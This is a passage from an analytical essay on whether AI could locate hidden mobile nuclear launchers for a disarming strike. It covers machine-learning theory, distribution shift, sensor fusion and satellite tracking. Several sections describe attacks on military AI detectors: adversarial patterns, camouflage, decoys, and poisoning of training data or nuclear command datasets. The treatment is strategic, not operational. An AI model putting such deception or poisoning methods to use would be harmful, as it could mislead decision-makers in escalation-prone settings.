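In other cases, the image does not contain enough information to identify the weapon. Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and their launchers look the same from above with either one. The Soviet missile trucks disguised as semi-trailers would have deliberately created this problem. The attacker would need other evidence, such as data from a different sensor, intercepted messages or a record of where the vehicle had been. Loss and Johnson are right that this gap exists, but it comes from the limits of images, so it would remain even if AI matched the best human analyst.

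### The curse of dimensionality and the bias–variance trade-off

Loss and Johnson also drew on machine-learning theory to argue that better algorithms could not make up for poor data. They first cited the "curse of dimensionality". A computer treats an image as a list of numbers, each of which is a dimension. With ten possible brightness levels for each pixel, two pixels can form 100 different images, and 100 pixels can form 10^100. A program that needed examples from every part of this range of possible images could never get enough. Distances between images also become less informative as pixels are added, because differences in thousands of irrelevant pixels can outweigh differences in the few that matter. They concluded that sharper images would need exponentially more memory and running time.

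The mathematics is correct for a program with no built-in assumptions about its inputs, but image classifiers have many. Neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, and a truck looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. The most common image-recognition networks of the 2010s exploited this by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. Their workload grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so doubling the resolution in both directions makes about four times as much work. Some newer designs compare every part of an image with every other part, so the same change can mean about 16 times as much work, a large increase but still far from exponential growth.

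Training also reduces the influence of unhelpful features, so Loss and Johnson were wrong to write that AI cannot discard them. The Missouri network took in about 268,000 numbers for each image and had only 101 missile sites to learn from, yet it recognised 99 percent of the sites held back for testing. The curse of dimensionality did not apply in full because the network had already trained on ordinary photographs and the researchers multiplied their examples by rotating and shifting the images.

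The bias–variance trade-off is about how closely a model should follow its training data. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different sample of launcher pictures. Bias is how far the average prediction of these models lies from the truth, and variance is how much their predictions differ from one another. If one measures error by squaring it, then:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

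A very simple model tends to have high bias because it cannot capture what launchers have in common, while a very flexible one tends to have high variance because it learns accidental details of its sample, such as the weather on the day of the photographs. With a fixed amount of data, reducing one often increases the other, as Loss and Johnson wrote. But the formula sets no minimum for bias and variance together. More data can reduce variance without adding bias, and earlier training on related images can have partly the same effect. The tradeoff is also less clear for very large networks, which can fit their training images perfectly and still do well on new ones.

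Loss and Johnson's argument holds up best for noise, the error that remains because the same input can have different correct answers, as with the Soviet semi-trailers. They wrote that some error is always irreducible, but this doesn't establish how much, which depends on the sensor and the target. The error may be tiny for an uncovered launcher in a sharp image and very large for a well-disguised one. A second sensor that can distinguish the vehicles would reduce it.

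### No best algorithm, and the travelling salesman

Loss and Johnson also argue that no algorithm can outperform all others on all problems. Loss cites a 1996 paper by David Wolpert. Its result, often called the "no free lunch" theorem, concerns performance averaged over every possible problem. For example, if three new images could each show a launcher or a truck, there are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the images look like, any method, including the most sophisticated network, will get 1.5 answers right on average, the same as tossing a coin for each image.

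The eight sets are not equally likely, because two almost identical pictures should nearly always get the same label. A method that relies on this regularity can do far better than chance on photographs, but does worse on strange problems that nobody needs to solve. The theorem also applies to human learners, and people can learn to tell tanks from trucks, so it does not limit how accurate a program designed for launchers could be.

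Choosing that program is still difficult in practice. *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared five ways of adapting three models to ten collections of satellite images with only a few labelled examples, and found no clear winner. Models that performed similarly before adaptation sometimes performed quite differently afterwards. An agency with few launcher pictures would have to use some of them for training and the rest for choosing between methods. The choice can matter a great deal. When the Missouri team switched to a newer network and slightly improved its training data, the list of candidate sites fell from about 2,100 to 354, and both versions found all 16 real sites.

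Loss and Johnson used the travelling salesman problem to show how badly AI scales. The task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Ten cities have about 3.6 million possible routes, and 60 cities have more routes than there are atoms in the known universe. For 120 cities, they wrote, even a computer with one processor for each of those atoms, each testing a trillion routes a second, would need longer than the age of the universe to test them all.

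This is true only of a computer that tries every route. Martin Grötschel found the shortest tour of 120 West German cities in 1977, according to the University of Waterloo's *120 Western German Cities*. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team found the shortest walking route between 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no shorter one exists for the travel times it used. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the team first solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a trip along different roads, then adds restrictions until only a real route is left. This rules out huge numbers of routes without examining them.

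The travelling salesman problem remains hard in the worst case, since no known method is fast for every list of cities, but it has little to do with recognising launchers. A typical trained network does a fixed amount of work on each image, so searching twice the area takes about twice the computing. The analogy would better suit planning drone flights over a search area, but a planner can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes a tour of the world that is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the best possible one.

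### Learning from a few examples

Loss and Johnson also claimed that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples, and so could not easily transfer knowledge from one area to another. This claim has held up less well than any of their other technical claims.

Developers usually get around a shortage of labels by training in two steps. They first train a large model, called a geospatial foundation model, on many aerial or satellite images, most of them unlabelled. Google's *Earth AI* (2025), for instance, describes a model that first learns by reconstructing images and then trains on labelled tasks, including object detection. Users can then adapt such a model with a small set of their own labels. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) points out that they can do so without showing those labels to the model's makers, which would suit an intelligence agency with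 secret pictures of launchers.

Refael, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME*, tested how much 30 labelled examples could help. Their Google Research system starts with a large model that picks out objects that might match a phrase, such as "large vehicle". The software selects 30 doubtful cases, a person marks each one right or wrong, and a small second classifier learns from the answers. The adaptation takes about a minute on an ordinary processor.

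The researchers measured average precision, a score that is high when a detector finds most of the real objects and ranks them above false detections. It rose from 32 to 54 percent on one public collection of aerial images and from 29 to 53 percent on another. For large vehicles, the class closest to a missile launcher, it rose from 32 to 87 percent. But that class includes ordinary trucks, so the result does not show that the system could tell a launcher from a truck.

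Thirty examples were enough because the large model's developers had already trained it on three million aerial images, and on another 67,000 in which people had labelled objects. But the method failed badly on some classes. The score for tennis courts in one collection fell from 77 to 1 percent. For airports and train stations, the first stage found no candidates, so the second had nothing to train on. A launcher search built this way would miss any launcher that the first stage overlooked, however many examples people labelled afterwards.

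Researchers disagree about how much training on satellite images helps. *Landsat-Bench* (Corley, Sharma and Crasto, 2025) found that it beat training on ordinary photographs by 4 and 5.1 percentage points on two tests. Those tests used Landsat satellite images, whose standard pixels are 30 metres across, large enough to contain an entire launcher. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) later cited evidence from classification tests that the advantage shrinks or disappears when researchers hold image size and data constant.

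The main finding of an audit of 152 papers was that the field's published results are hard to compare. In 252 cases, at least two papers reported a score for the same model on the same test, using the same type of procedure. Most of the scores agreed closely, but in 47 cases they differed by at least five percentage points. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. The difference between finding 99 percent and 99.95 percent of launchers could decide whether a disarming strike succeeds, and published results are too inconsistent to establish a difference that small. The audit covered academic work, and military systems may be better tested.

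General-purpose AI systems have made the largest advance in learning from few examples. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues, who created the test, reported in May 2025 that the best AI system scored 3.0 percent. The best score in a table OpenAI published in September 2026 was 95.0 percent. This is the company's own figure, but even a much lower score would contradict the claim that AI cannot learn concepts from a few examples.

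Success at these puzzles does not carry over directly to finding launchers. A puzzle's examples are clean, correct and sufficient to find the rule, but a satellite image may lack the one detail that separates a launcher from a truck. Each puzzle also has an answer, whereas nearly all the vehicles in a launcher search are irrelevant, and a puzzle score does not measure how often a system would flag them by mistake. Even finding 95 percent of launchers would be far from enough for a strike that has to destroy them all. The owner of a launcher can also change the patterns a system has learned to recognize, while a puzzle's rule stays fixed.

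## Changing conditions and deliberate deception

A detector's test results predict its performance elsewhere only if the new images resemble the test images. Loss and Johnson based their premise about predictable settings on this dependence, and they expected a high risk of catastrophic failure in new settings. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes a related argument about institutions, that commercial AI succeeds in orderly conditions that war may not provide. Changes in season, terrain or sensors can make images unfamiliar, and an adversary can also do this deliberately.

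### When the images change

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. A hypothetical detector misses 1 percent of launchers on bare ground and 40 percent of launchers in snow. Its developers test it on a collection in which 5 percent of the launchers stand in snow, so they measure a miss rate of about 3 percent. An intelligence agency then uses the same software in winter over a northern country, where 80 percent of the launchers stand in snow, and the miss rate rises to about 32 percent.

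Project Maven had a similar weakness. According to a summary on the news service Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's AI did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. The military has kept developing Maven, so these figures are better evidence of how much snow can reduce accuracy than of how well the system works now.

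Snow changes how images look without changing their correct labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on object detection, calls this covariate shift. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes or new ones appear, as might happen if a country introduced a new kind of launcher. The survey also describes changes in surroundings, such as the difference between a car on a street and one in a parking lot. A network trained only on launchers parked on concrete pads may have partly learned to recognise the pads, and would then do worse when the same launchers were under trees.

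A change of sensor can hurt a model's performance as much as a change of season. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) tested a model on images from the Kanyini satellite instead of the sensor that supplied its original data. The model's accuracy at detecting cloud fell by 48.2 percent, and its false positive rate rose by 54.2 percent. The paper attributes this to differences in calibration, noise and the way each sensor responds to bands of light, which make the same surface produce different numbers. But the model mapped floods slightly better on the Kanyini images.

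*SwiftGS* (2026) describes another model that worked well with new sensors. It calculates the height of the ground and buildings from satellite pictures. After training on images from one commercial satellite, its average error was only 8 to 12 percent higher on images from two others. But measuring heights is a different task from recognising vehicles, and the results for object detectors are less encouraging. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested programs that look for whatever object a user names. It scored them from 0 to 1, where a high score requires finding most of the real objects with few false reports. The best score on the easiest collection of images was 0.53. Scores fell furthest on a collection that required the programs to distinguish 37 closely related types of vehicles, ships and buildings. Some of that decline probably reflects harder images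 rather than unfamiliar ones, but telling a launcher from a truck requires a similarly fine distinction.

Loss and Johnson were therefore too sweeping about catastrophic failure. A change of conditions can degrade performance severely or not at all. An attacker would find the effect hard to predict, since the same satellite spoiled performance on one task and improved it on another. Retraining may take few examples, since the Google system described earlier adapted with 30, but the examples must come from the new conditions and be correctly labeled. An agency that has never identified a launcher in its new hiding place has no such examples.

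### Confident and wrong

A model's confidence in its own output can be misleading, as the United States Air Force found when it tested an experimental target recogniser. The developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right only about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence estimate was 90 percent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test in 2021, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, Air Force Times reports.

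The way a typical classifier calculates confidence explains how this can happen. The network adds up the evidence for and against "launcher" in a single number, z, and converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 50 percent, a z of 2 gives 88 percent and a z of 5 gives more than 99 percent. The formula does not measure whether the image resembles the training images, and a classifier with only two categories cannot label an image as "neither". If the network has learned to treat length and straight edges as evidence of a launcher, a very long barge on a river may produce a higher z than any real launcher.

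Developers can calibrate the program by adjusting the conversion so that about 90 percent of the images given a confidence of 90 percent show launchers. Calibration has the same weakness as the original test, because developers have to use images they already have. In the Air Force example, a commander who trusted the program's figure would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, when in fact about three in four were.

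A separate program can check whether incoming images differ from the training images. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compares three freely available tools for drones with limited computing power. The tools differed in what they detected and how long they took, so users face a trade-off between sensitivity and speed. Even with a perfect tool, an attacker would learn only that the scores for a certain valley are untrustworthy, and would still not know whether there was a launcher there.

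### What an opponent can change

An opponent who knew about the weakness in the snow example could park every launcher in snow and raise the miss rate to 40 percent. Against an intelligent opponent, average performance matters less than performance in the worst conditions the opponent can arrange.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, demonstrated this with eight Marines and a detector trained to recognise Marines. Lawfare recounts that all eight got past it, some by somersaulting, some by hiding under a cardboard box and one by imitating a fir tree. A human guard would almost certainly have noticed a moving cardboard box, but the detector had learned to recognise people walking. The test was small, and the tricks would be easy to add to the next training set, but the Marines would then have tried something else.

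The owner of missile launchers can make a detector less reliable in several ways. Camouflage causes false negatives by removing or covering the features that the detector relies on. Decoys cause false positives by supplying those features where there is no launcher. A changed vehicle design, such as a new cab or a different cover over the missile, makes old training images less representative of the launcher. The detector also loses clues from the surroundings if launchers stop travelling with their usual support vehicles or using their usual sites, as Iran's did when it dispersed and hid them in 2026.

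Adversarial patterns are markings that an opponent designs by computer to exploit the way a network adds up evidence. A small change to one part of an image barely affects the total, but many small changes that shift the total the same way can reverse the network's answer, even if a person notices nothing odd. This is much easier to do with a digital file than with a real vehicle. A painted pattern must work from different angles and distances and in different light, and its designer may not know what network the other side uses.

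Poisoning acts earlier, on the training data. If an opponent can get pictures of launchers labelled as trucks, the network learns the mistake and repeats it wherever it is used. Kallenborn proposed that the United States consider changing the labels in an adversary's training data, which could corrupt every system built on that data. Such an attack is more effective when images are scarce, as they are for launchers. Ten wrong labels would spoil a tenth of a collection of 100 launcher pictures but would hardly matter among a million pictures of trucks. An agency may be able to keep intruders away from its pictures, but it still photographs only what the launchers' owner lets it see. The owner can therefore poison the collection without having access to it, by always parading its missiles on one kind of vehicle and deploying them on another.

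Kallenborn also proposed that the United States protect its submarines with false signals, using acoustic emitters that sound like submarines and uncrewed underwater vehicles built to imitate them. He said Russia was reportedly developing such vehicles. He offered no test of whether these decoys would work.

The People's Liberation Army already trains troops in "counter-AI warfare", according to Singer and Graham (2025) in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*. Troops learn to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's computers. Defense One (2025) describes products that Chinese firms sell for this, including camouflage meant to hide a vehicle from all three kinds of sensor and full-size inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with moving parts. The performance claims come from the sellers. Deception is mostly a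 lawful method of war, as Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) notes, so a treaty is unlikely to stop the trade.

### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who co-wrote the 2018 report on AI and nuclear war, generalizes from these weaknesses in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that AI may help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. Lin's (2025) review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, gives two reasons why more sensors and faster computers would not reveal hidden forces.

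Some of the data will be false, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore. The analyst cannot get that theory from the data alone, because any data that seemed to support it might also be false. If the theory is wrong, more data can make the conclusion worse.

Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Many arrangements of forces can fit the same sensor reports, and the computation needed to find the right one can grow beyond what any available computer can handle. If a satellite records 10 identical trucks on one pass and 10 on the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the first set with the second. Each further pass multiplies the number of possible histories by about 3.6 million.

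Lin notes that the result applies only to the worst case. Typical battlefields may be manageable, and an approximate answer may be good enough if the designers understand the problem well. Loss and Johnson's use of the travelling salesman problem failed for this reason. But a launcher's owner can deliberately make the search resemble the worst case, a difficulty that does not arise in the travelling salesman problem. Geist's first reason is still the stronger one. If the 10 trucks are identical and any of them could have reached any position, no amount of computing will find the answer, because the data do not contain it.

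Geist's third point is that the hider knows more than the searcher. A state can photograph its own launchers from every angle and in all weather, test disguises against its own detector, and keep the ones that work. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, describe how to automate this with two networks. One produces fake sensor data, the other tries to distinguish it from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated deception planner a "fog of war machine". Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, writes that the machines in Geist's book combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. The searcher needs real examples to train a program that detects fakes, and the hider can limit the searcher's access to them.

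This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the hider has a distribution-shift problem too. It tests its disguises on its own copy of the enemy's detector, but the enemy's actual sensors and software may differ from that copy. Geist and Blumenthal admit that deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. The hider can tolerate this risk better than the enemy can, though, because a disarming strike fails if even a few disguises work.

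Other researchers have since given deception similar weight. The Australian Department of Defence's 2021 paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* summed up AI's main near-term military use as "find and fool", because AI is excellent at finding things in clutter and also easy to deceive. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advised the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

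### A decoy under three sensors

The opposing view is that deception becomes too expensive once the searcher combines many kinds of sensor. Lin quotes several writers who hold it. Paul Bracken expects AI to fuse data from different sensors with a "synergistic effect". Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, fears that widespread sensing and data analysis will make mobile missiles and submarines reliably detectable. Kallenborn expected swarms of drones with different sensors to reduce false positives, with people checking the results. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further, arguing that superintelligent AI could create windows of opportunity for a disarming strike. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts their view with Geist's.

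An inflatable decoy of a missile launcher may look real on camera. To fool radar as well, it has to reflect radio waves as a large metal vehicle would. To fool an infrared sensor, it has to be warm in the right places and cool at the right rate after it stops. Each requirement makes the decoy more expensive and gives its builder another chance to make a mistake. Fusion, which combines data from different sensors, therefore makes convincing decoys harder to build, but the searcher also has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree.

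Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 400 decoys. Each of three sensors correctly recognises 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes half of the decoys for launchers, and the errors are independent. These figures are illustrative. The searcher can report an object as a launcher when all three sensors indicate one, when at least two do, or when any one does:

| Sensors that must indicate a launcher | Launchers reported | Decoys reported | Chance that all 100 launchers are reported |
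|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86 | 50 | 0.00002% |
| At least two | 99 | 200 | 48% |
| Any one | 99.99 | 350 | 99% |

The strictest rule rules out seven in eight decoys, as Bracken's side would expect, but it also rules out 14 launchers. An attacker who wants to limit damage might accept missing those launchers. One who wants to disarm the country has to use the loosest rule and attack about 450 objects. At two warheads each, that takes 900 warheads, about half of the roughly 1,750 that Kallenborn said the United States had deployed in 2019. The decoys are therefore still effective, even though each sensor exposes half of them.

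If infrared sensors improved enough to recognise every launcher and reject every decoy on their own, the attacker could ignore the other two sensors and all 400 decoys. The owner could respond by building warmer decoys. It could also insulate the launchers so that they look as cold as the existing decoys, which may be cheaper than improving the decoys.

The assumption of independent errors also favours the attacker. Chinese firms advertise camouflage that works against all three sensors at once. Such camouflage would tend to make the sensors miss the same launchers, and the loosest rule would then miss far more than one launcher in 10,000. Other vehicles can also resemble launchers by chance. Loss quotes the official American study of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that aircrews had attacked tanker trucks whose infrared and radar signatures were impossible to distinguish from those of Iraqi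 missile launchers. Today's sensors are much better, but those trucks were not designed to deceive.

Geist and Blumenthal doubt that fusion software is as capable as its supporters hope. They wrote in 2019 that existing systems worked fairly well in uncluttered conditions but deteriorated rapidly in harder ones, and that wrong assumptions built into the software would produce wrong conclusions however intelligent it was. Software has improved since, so the first criticism may be out of date. But better software does not correct wrong assumptions, and a searcher who assumes that launchers are always warm will still miss insulated ones.

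### False data in a state's own systems

Deception can save launchers without deterring an attack. If false data lead an attacker to believe that it has found every launcher, it may strike and start the war that the launchers were meant to prevent, and the owner will then retaliate with those that survive. The owner is safer if the attacker suspects that it has been fooled. Complete secrecy about countermeasures therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits, because an attacker cannot be deterred by disguises it has never considered.

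In early warning, the attacker knows more than the defender because it builds the missiles and chooses when and from where to launch them. If a warning system has learned from past tests and simulations, the attacker has a strong incentive to make the real attack look different from both. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) warns that adversaries could also falsify the datasets behind a state's nuclear command software or break into the data flowing through it. Keeping the system off the internet is not a complete defence. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010 even though their computers had no outside connection. Attackers could also gain access through contractors.

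Wehsener and colleagues expect poisoned data to lead to either inadvertent escalation or paralysis. Leaders can escalate if they believe a false report. They can be paralyzed even if they don't believe any particular false report, because knowing that some of their data may be false gives them reason to doubt all of it, including a true warning. In the team's tabletop exercise, players trusted human sources more than machine ones. This would protect them from some false alarms, but it would also lead them to discount some accurate machine reports.

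A nuclear-armed state has little to gain from convincing its rival that it is under attack, but a third party might want to start a war between the two, and may not need to break into their systems to do so. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* cites a 2016 case in which a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, before Israel's defence ministry exposed the story as false. The minister made his mistake in public, and there was time to correct it. Software that collected the same story as evidence of Israeli intentions could include it in a summary for leaders, who would find it harder to see the source.

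## Sensors, tracking and submarines

An attacker who recognises a launcher in a picture knows only where it was when the sensor took the picture. The sensor first had to be pointed at the right place. The attacker must then track the launcher as it moves, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it leaves. Loss and Johnson's technical case is almost entirely about recognition. The other steps depend more on orbits, weather, radio links and missile flight times, which a better classifier does little to change.

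### From a picture to a strike

A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be about 75 kilometres from where a satellite photographed it by the time missiles arrive. This illustration assumes that the satellite needs 10 minutes to send its picture to the ground, analysts need an hour to find the launcher in it, crews need 12 minutes to aim their missiles, and the missiles fly for 30 minutes, a total of 112 minutes. The aiming and flight times are realistic. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) cites a 1988 analysis which found that the United States could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. Fetter and Sankaran give flight times of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range missiles fired from land or from submarines.

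Software that finds the launcher in one minute instead of 60 cuts the chain to 53 minutes and the distance the launcher could travel to 35 kilometres. The area in which it might be shrinks from about 17,500 square kilometres to about 3,900. This is a large gain, but even instant recognition would save only one more minute.

Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, thinks attackers will also need AI to aim a mix of sensors, from drones and satellites to tracked phones and hacked computers, and to link them to weapons.

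A launcher that has been located can still move before a missile arrives. Fetter and Sankaran explain that an American ballistic missile releases its warheads about 10 minutes after launch, and that the warheads cannot manoeuvre after that. The United States has also chosen not to let its nuclear missiles receive new target data in flight, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the link. An attacker using these missiles therefore has to cover every place the launcher could reach during the flight.

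In 30 minutes the launcher can drive 20 kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres (again an illustrative figure), an attacker needs seven warheads to cover the 40 kilometres where the launcher might be on a single road, and at least 45 if it can drive in any direction. Fetter and Sankaran give similar ranges, from several to a dozen warheads for a launcher that has to stay on one road and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or leave them. Against 100 launchers, the attacker in this example needs 700 warheads if each launcher stays on one road and 4,500 if each can drive in any direction. The United States had roughly 1,750 warheads deployed in 2019. The road network can therefore matter as much to the attacker as the software.

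In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar satellite system could continuously track China's DF-31 launchers, but concluded that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

A drone or stealth bomber that found the launcher and attacked it on the spot would avoid most of the delay, but it would have to survive over the adversary's territory. According to Fetter and Sankaran, several American drones meant to penetrate strong air defences are still at an early experimental stage.

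### How far a launcher gets between satellite passes

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second and soon passes out of sight of any one place. A mobile missile launcher can then move unobserved until the next satellite arrives. If it drives at speed v for a time t, it can be up to vt away, so the area to search is up to π(vt)². Halving the time between passes cuts this area to a quarter.

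The table assumes that launchers travel at 40 kilometres an hour and that there is one truck of similar size for every 10 square kilometres. The real area would be smaller because launchers stay mostly on roads.

| Time between passes | Greatest distance | Area to search | Similar trucks in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,400 km² | 8,040 |
| 48 minutes | 32 km | 3,200 km² | 320 |
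| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 14 |
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² | 0.1 |

The first two rows correspond to real plans. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites, which could photograph a given place an average of six times a day and show objects half a metre across. Planet intended to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. Its more than 150 smaller Dove satellites photographed the whole Earth daily, but each pixel covered 4 metres, so a large launcher would be only a few pixels long.

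The bottom row matters most for Loss and Johnson's argument. With a pass every minute, usually only one vehicle could be the launcher, so the attacker does not need to recognise it again. An attacker who watched a launcher leave its garrison and never lost sight of it could do without a good classifier, so good tracking can get round the shortage of training pictures.

Following a launcher continuously requires very high accuracy, though. If the tracking system has a 99.9 percent chance of following the launcher correctly from one minute to the next, its chance of following it for a whole day, or 1,440 minutes, is 0.999^1440, or about 24 percent. To reach 95 percent, the system could make no more than about one mistake in 28,000 updates. If the system loses the launcher, the attacker may find it again, but would need the classifier to distinguish it from other trucks.

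### Optical and radar satellites

Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 percent of all hours over land. They found from hourly weather data for 2021 that satellites could have seen two American submarine bases and two bomber bases at the same moment for less than 1 percent of the year. More satellites or better software would not have raised that figure.

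Radar works at night and through cloud. A synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to make pictures as sharp as those from a much larger antenna. It is best at showing stationary objects. Moving-target indication, another radar mode, detects the Doppler shift, which is the change in an echo's frequency when an object is approaching or receding. For an object approaching at speed v, the shift is 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength.

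Radar has difficulty detecting a moving launcher from space because the satellite moves nearly 700 times as fast as the launcher. The satellite's motion produces large Doppler shifts in echoes from the ground, and the launcher's motion changes the shift only slightly. A launcher driving across the radar's line of sight adds almost no shift, and a parked one adds none. The radar then has to switch to imaging, and a person or software has to work out which of the parked vehicles is the launcher.

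Mountains can block a radar's slanting view, and dense trees weaken its signal. Neither a radar nor a camera can see into a tunnel. If a launcher enters a tunnel with several exits, the attacker has to watch all of them and cannot tell from an empty road outside whether the launcher is still there.

In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, its most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched a given area for fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time, with an average wait of 2.5 to 6.5 minutes for a satellite. Congress had cancelled an earlier radar satellite programme because of its cost.

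The most detailed public model comes from *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering (MacDonald, 2021). MacDonald designed constellations of radar satellites and ran many randomised simulations to test whether they would detect launchers. He also modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position and covered the uncertain area with warheads, much as in the example above. He simulated attacks on two adversaries based on real nuclear forces, one comparable to the attacker and one weaker. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap countermeasures, some of which states already have, would defeat the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to endanger mobile missiles.

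The cost barrier may not last. Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites, each weighing 85 kilograms and costing $5 million to $10 million, and that at least four other companies planned similar constellations. Each satellite covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the budget office's radars would have covered, so 2,100 of them could match the coverage of the 21 large ones, for $10 billion to $21 billion. Launching them would add less than $1 billion at the price per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for a large SpaceX rocket.

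Equal area does not mean equal performance, because a radar needs a large antenna to detect slow-moving vehicles. But Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as it expanded military surveillance and targeting from space, and the United States had begun to build large constellations of small military satellites. MacDonald's finding about countermeasures will therefore probably hold longer than his price estimate.

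The launchers' owner could also attack the satellites. A constellation of hundreds can lose several and keep working, but the gaps between passes grow, and by the table above an attacker who needs a pass every minute can tolerate few gaps. Some analysts think nobody can defend satellites for long against an opponent like China, but Burdette (2025) points out that such claims tend to be about whether individual satellites survive. Shooting at satellites would also reveal to the attacker that the owner expected a strike.

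### What spies, intercepts and analysts add

Kallenborn's main objection to Loss and Johnson was that AI never works alone. He pointed out that agents can steal plans and technical details, aircraft and satellites can record activity at bases, and analysts can use what they know of an adversary's habits to narrow a search.

Long and Green give the history behind this argument. In the 1950s most analysts at RAND thought the Soviet Union was too large and secretive for the United States to find its air bases. Meanwhile American intelligence was interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, including prisoners and German scientists, and using the results to choose targets. Spy planes and satellites later photographed the rest. Outsiders were pessimistic because the successes were secret, and Long and Green think outsiders have been pessimistic about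 tracking mobile missiles for the same reason.

The Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25 missile in 1985, and that July President Reagan's administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. Part of the programme used intercepted radio signals. Several satellites receiving the same transmission can locate its source, but only to within several kilometres. The content of the messages can give a far more precise position. If a launcher's crew reports reaching "Location XYZ" and other intelligence has already shown where that is, the report reveals the launcher's position. The convoy's fuel tanker, command vehicle and guards also use radios, which can reveal the launcher even if its own crew keeps silent.

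The programme also included a stealthy high-altitude drone that would have followed launchers over Soviet territory. It was extremely expensive, and the United States cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

It is hard to judge how well any of this worked, and Long and Green acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive. An official history by the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals, had two pages on mobile missiles, but censors removed both before its release. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepts had revealed the positions of Soviet missile trains, and an American intelligence historian has made a similar claim.

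The programme's target is better documented. The United States wanted to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force. Meeting that target against 100 launchers would have left as many as 25 to 50 intact, so it fell well short of a disarming strike. Long and Green make a strong case that mobile missiles are easier to find than most scholars thought, and that this could reduce the damage from retaliation, but they take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time.

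Their method also depends on knowing how launchers normally behave, which they stress takes long observation. But a force may behave differently when war is near, and Bracken notes that no country had ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. An attacker would have to predict the launchers' behaviour in a situation it had never observed. This is another case of distribution shift, and it affects the analysts as well as the software.

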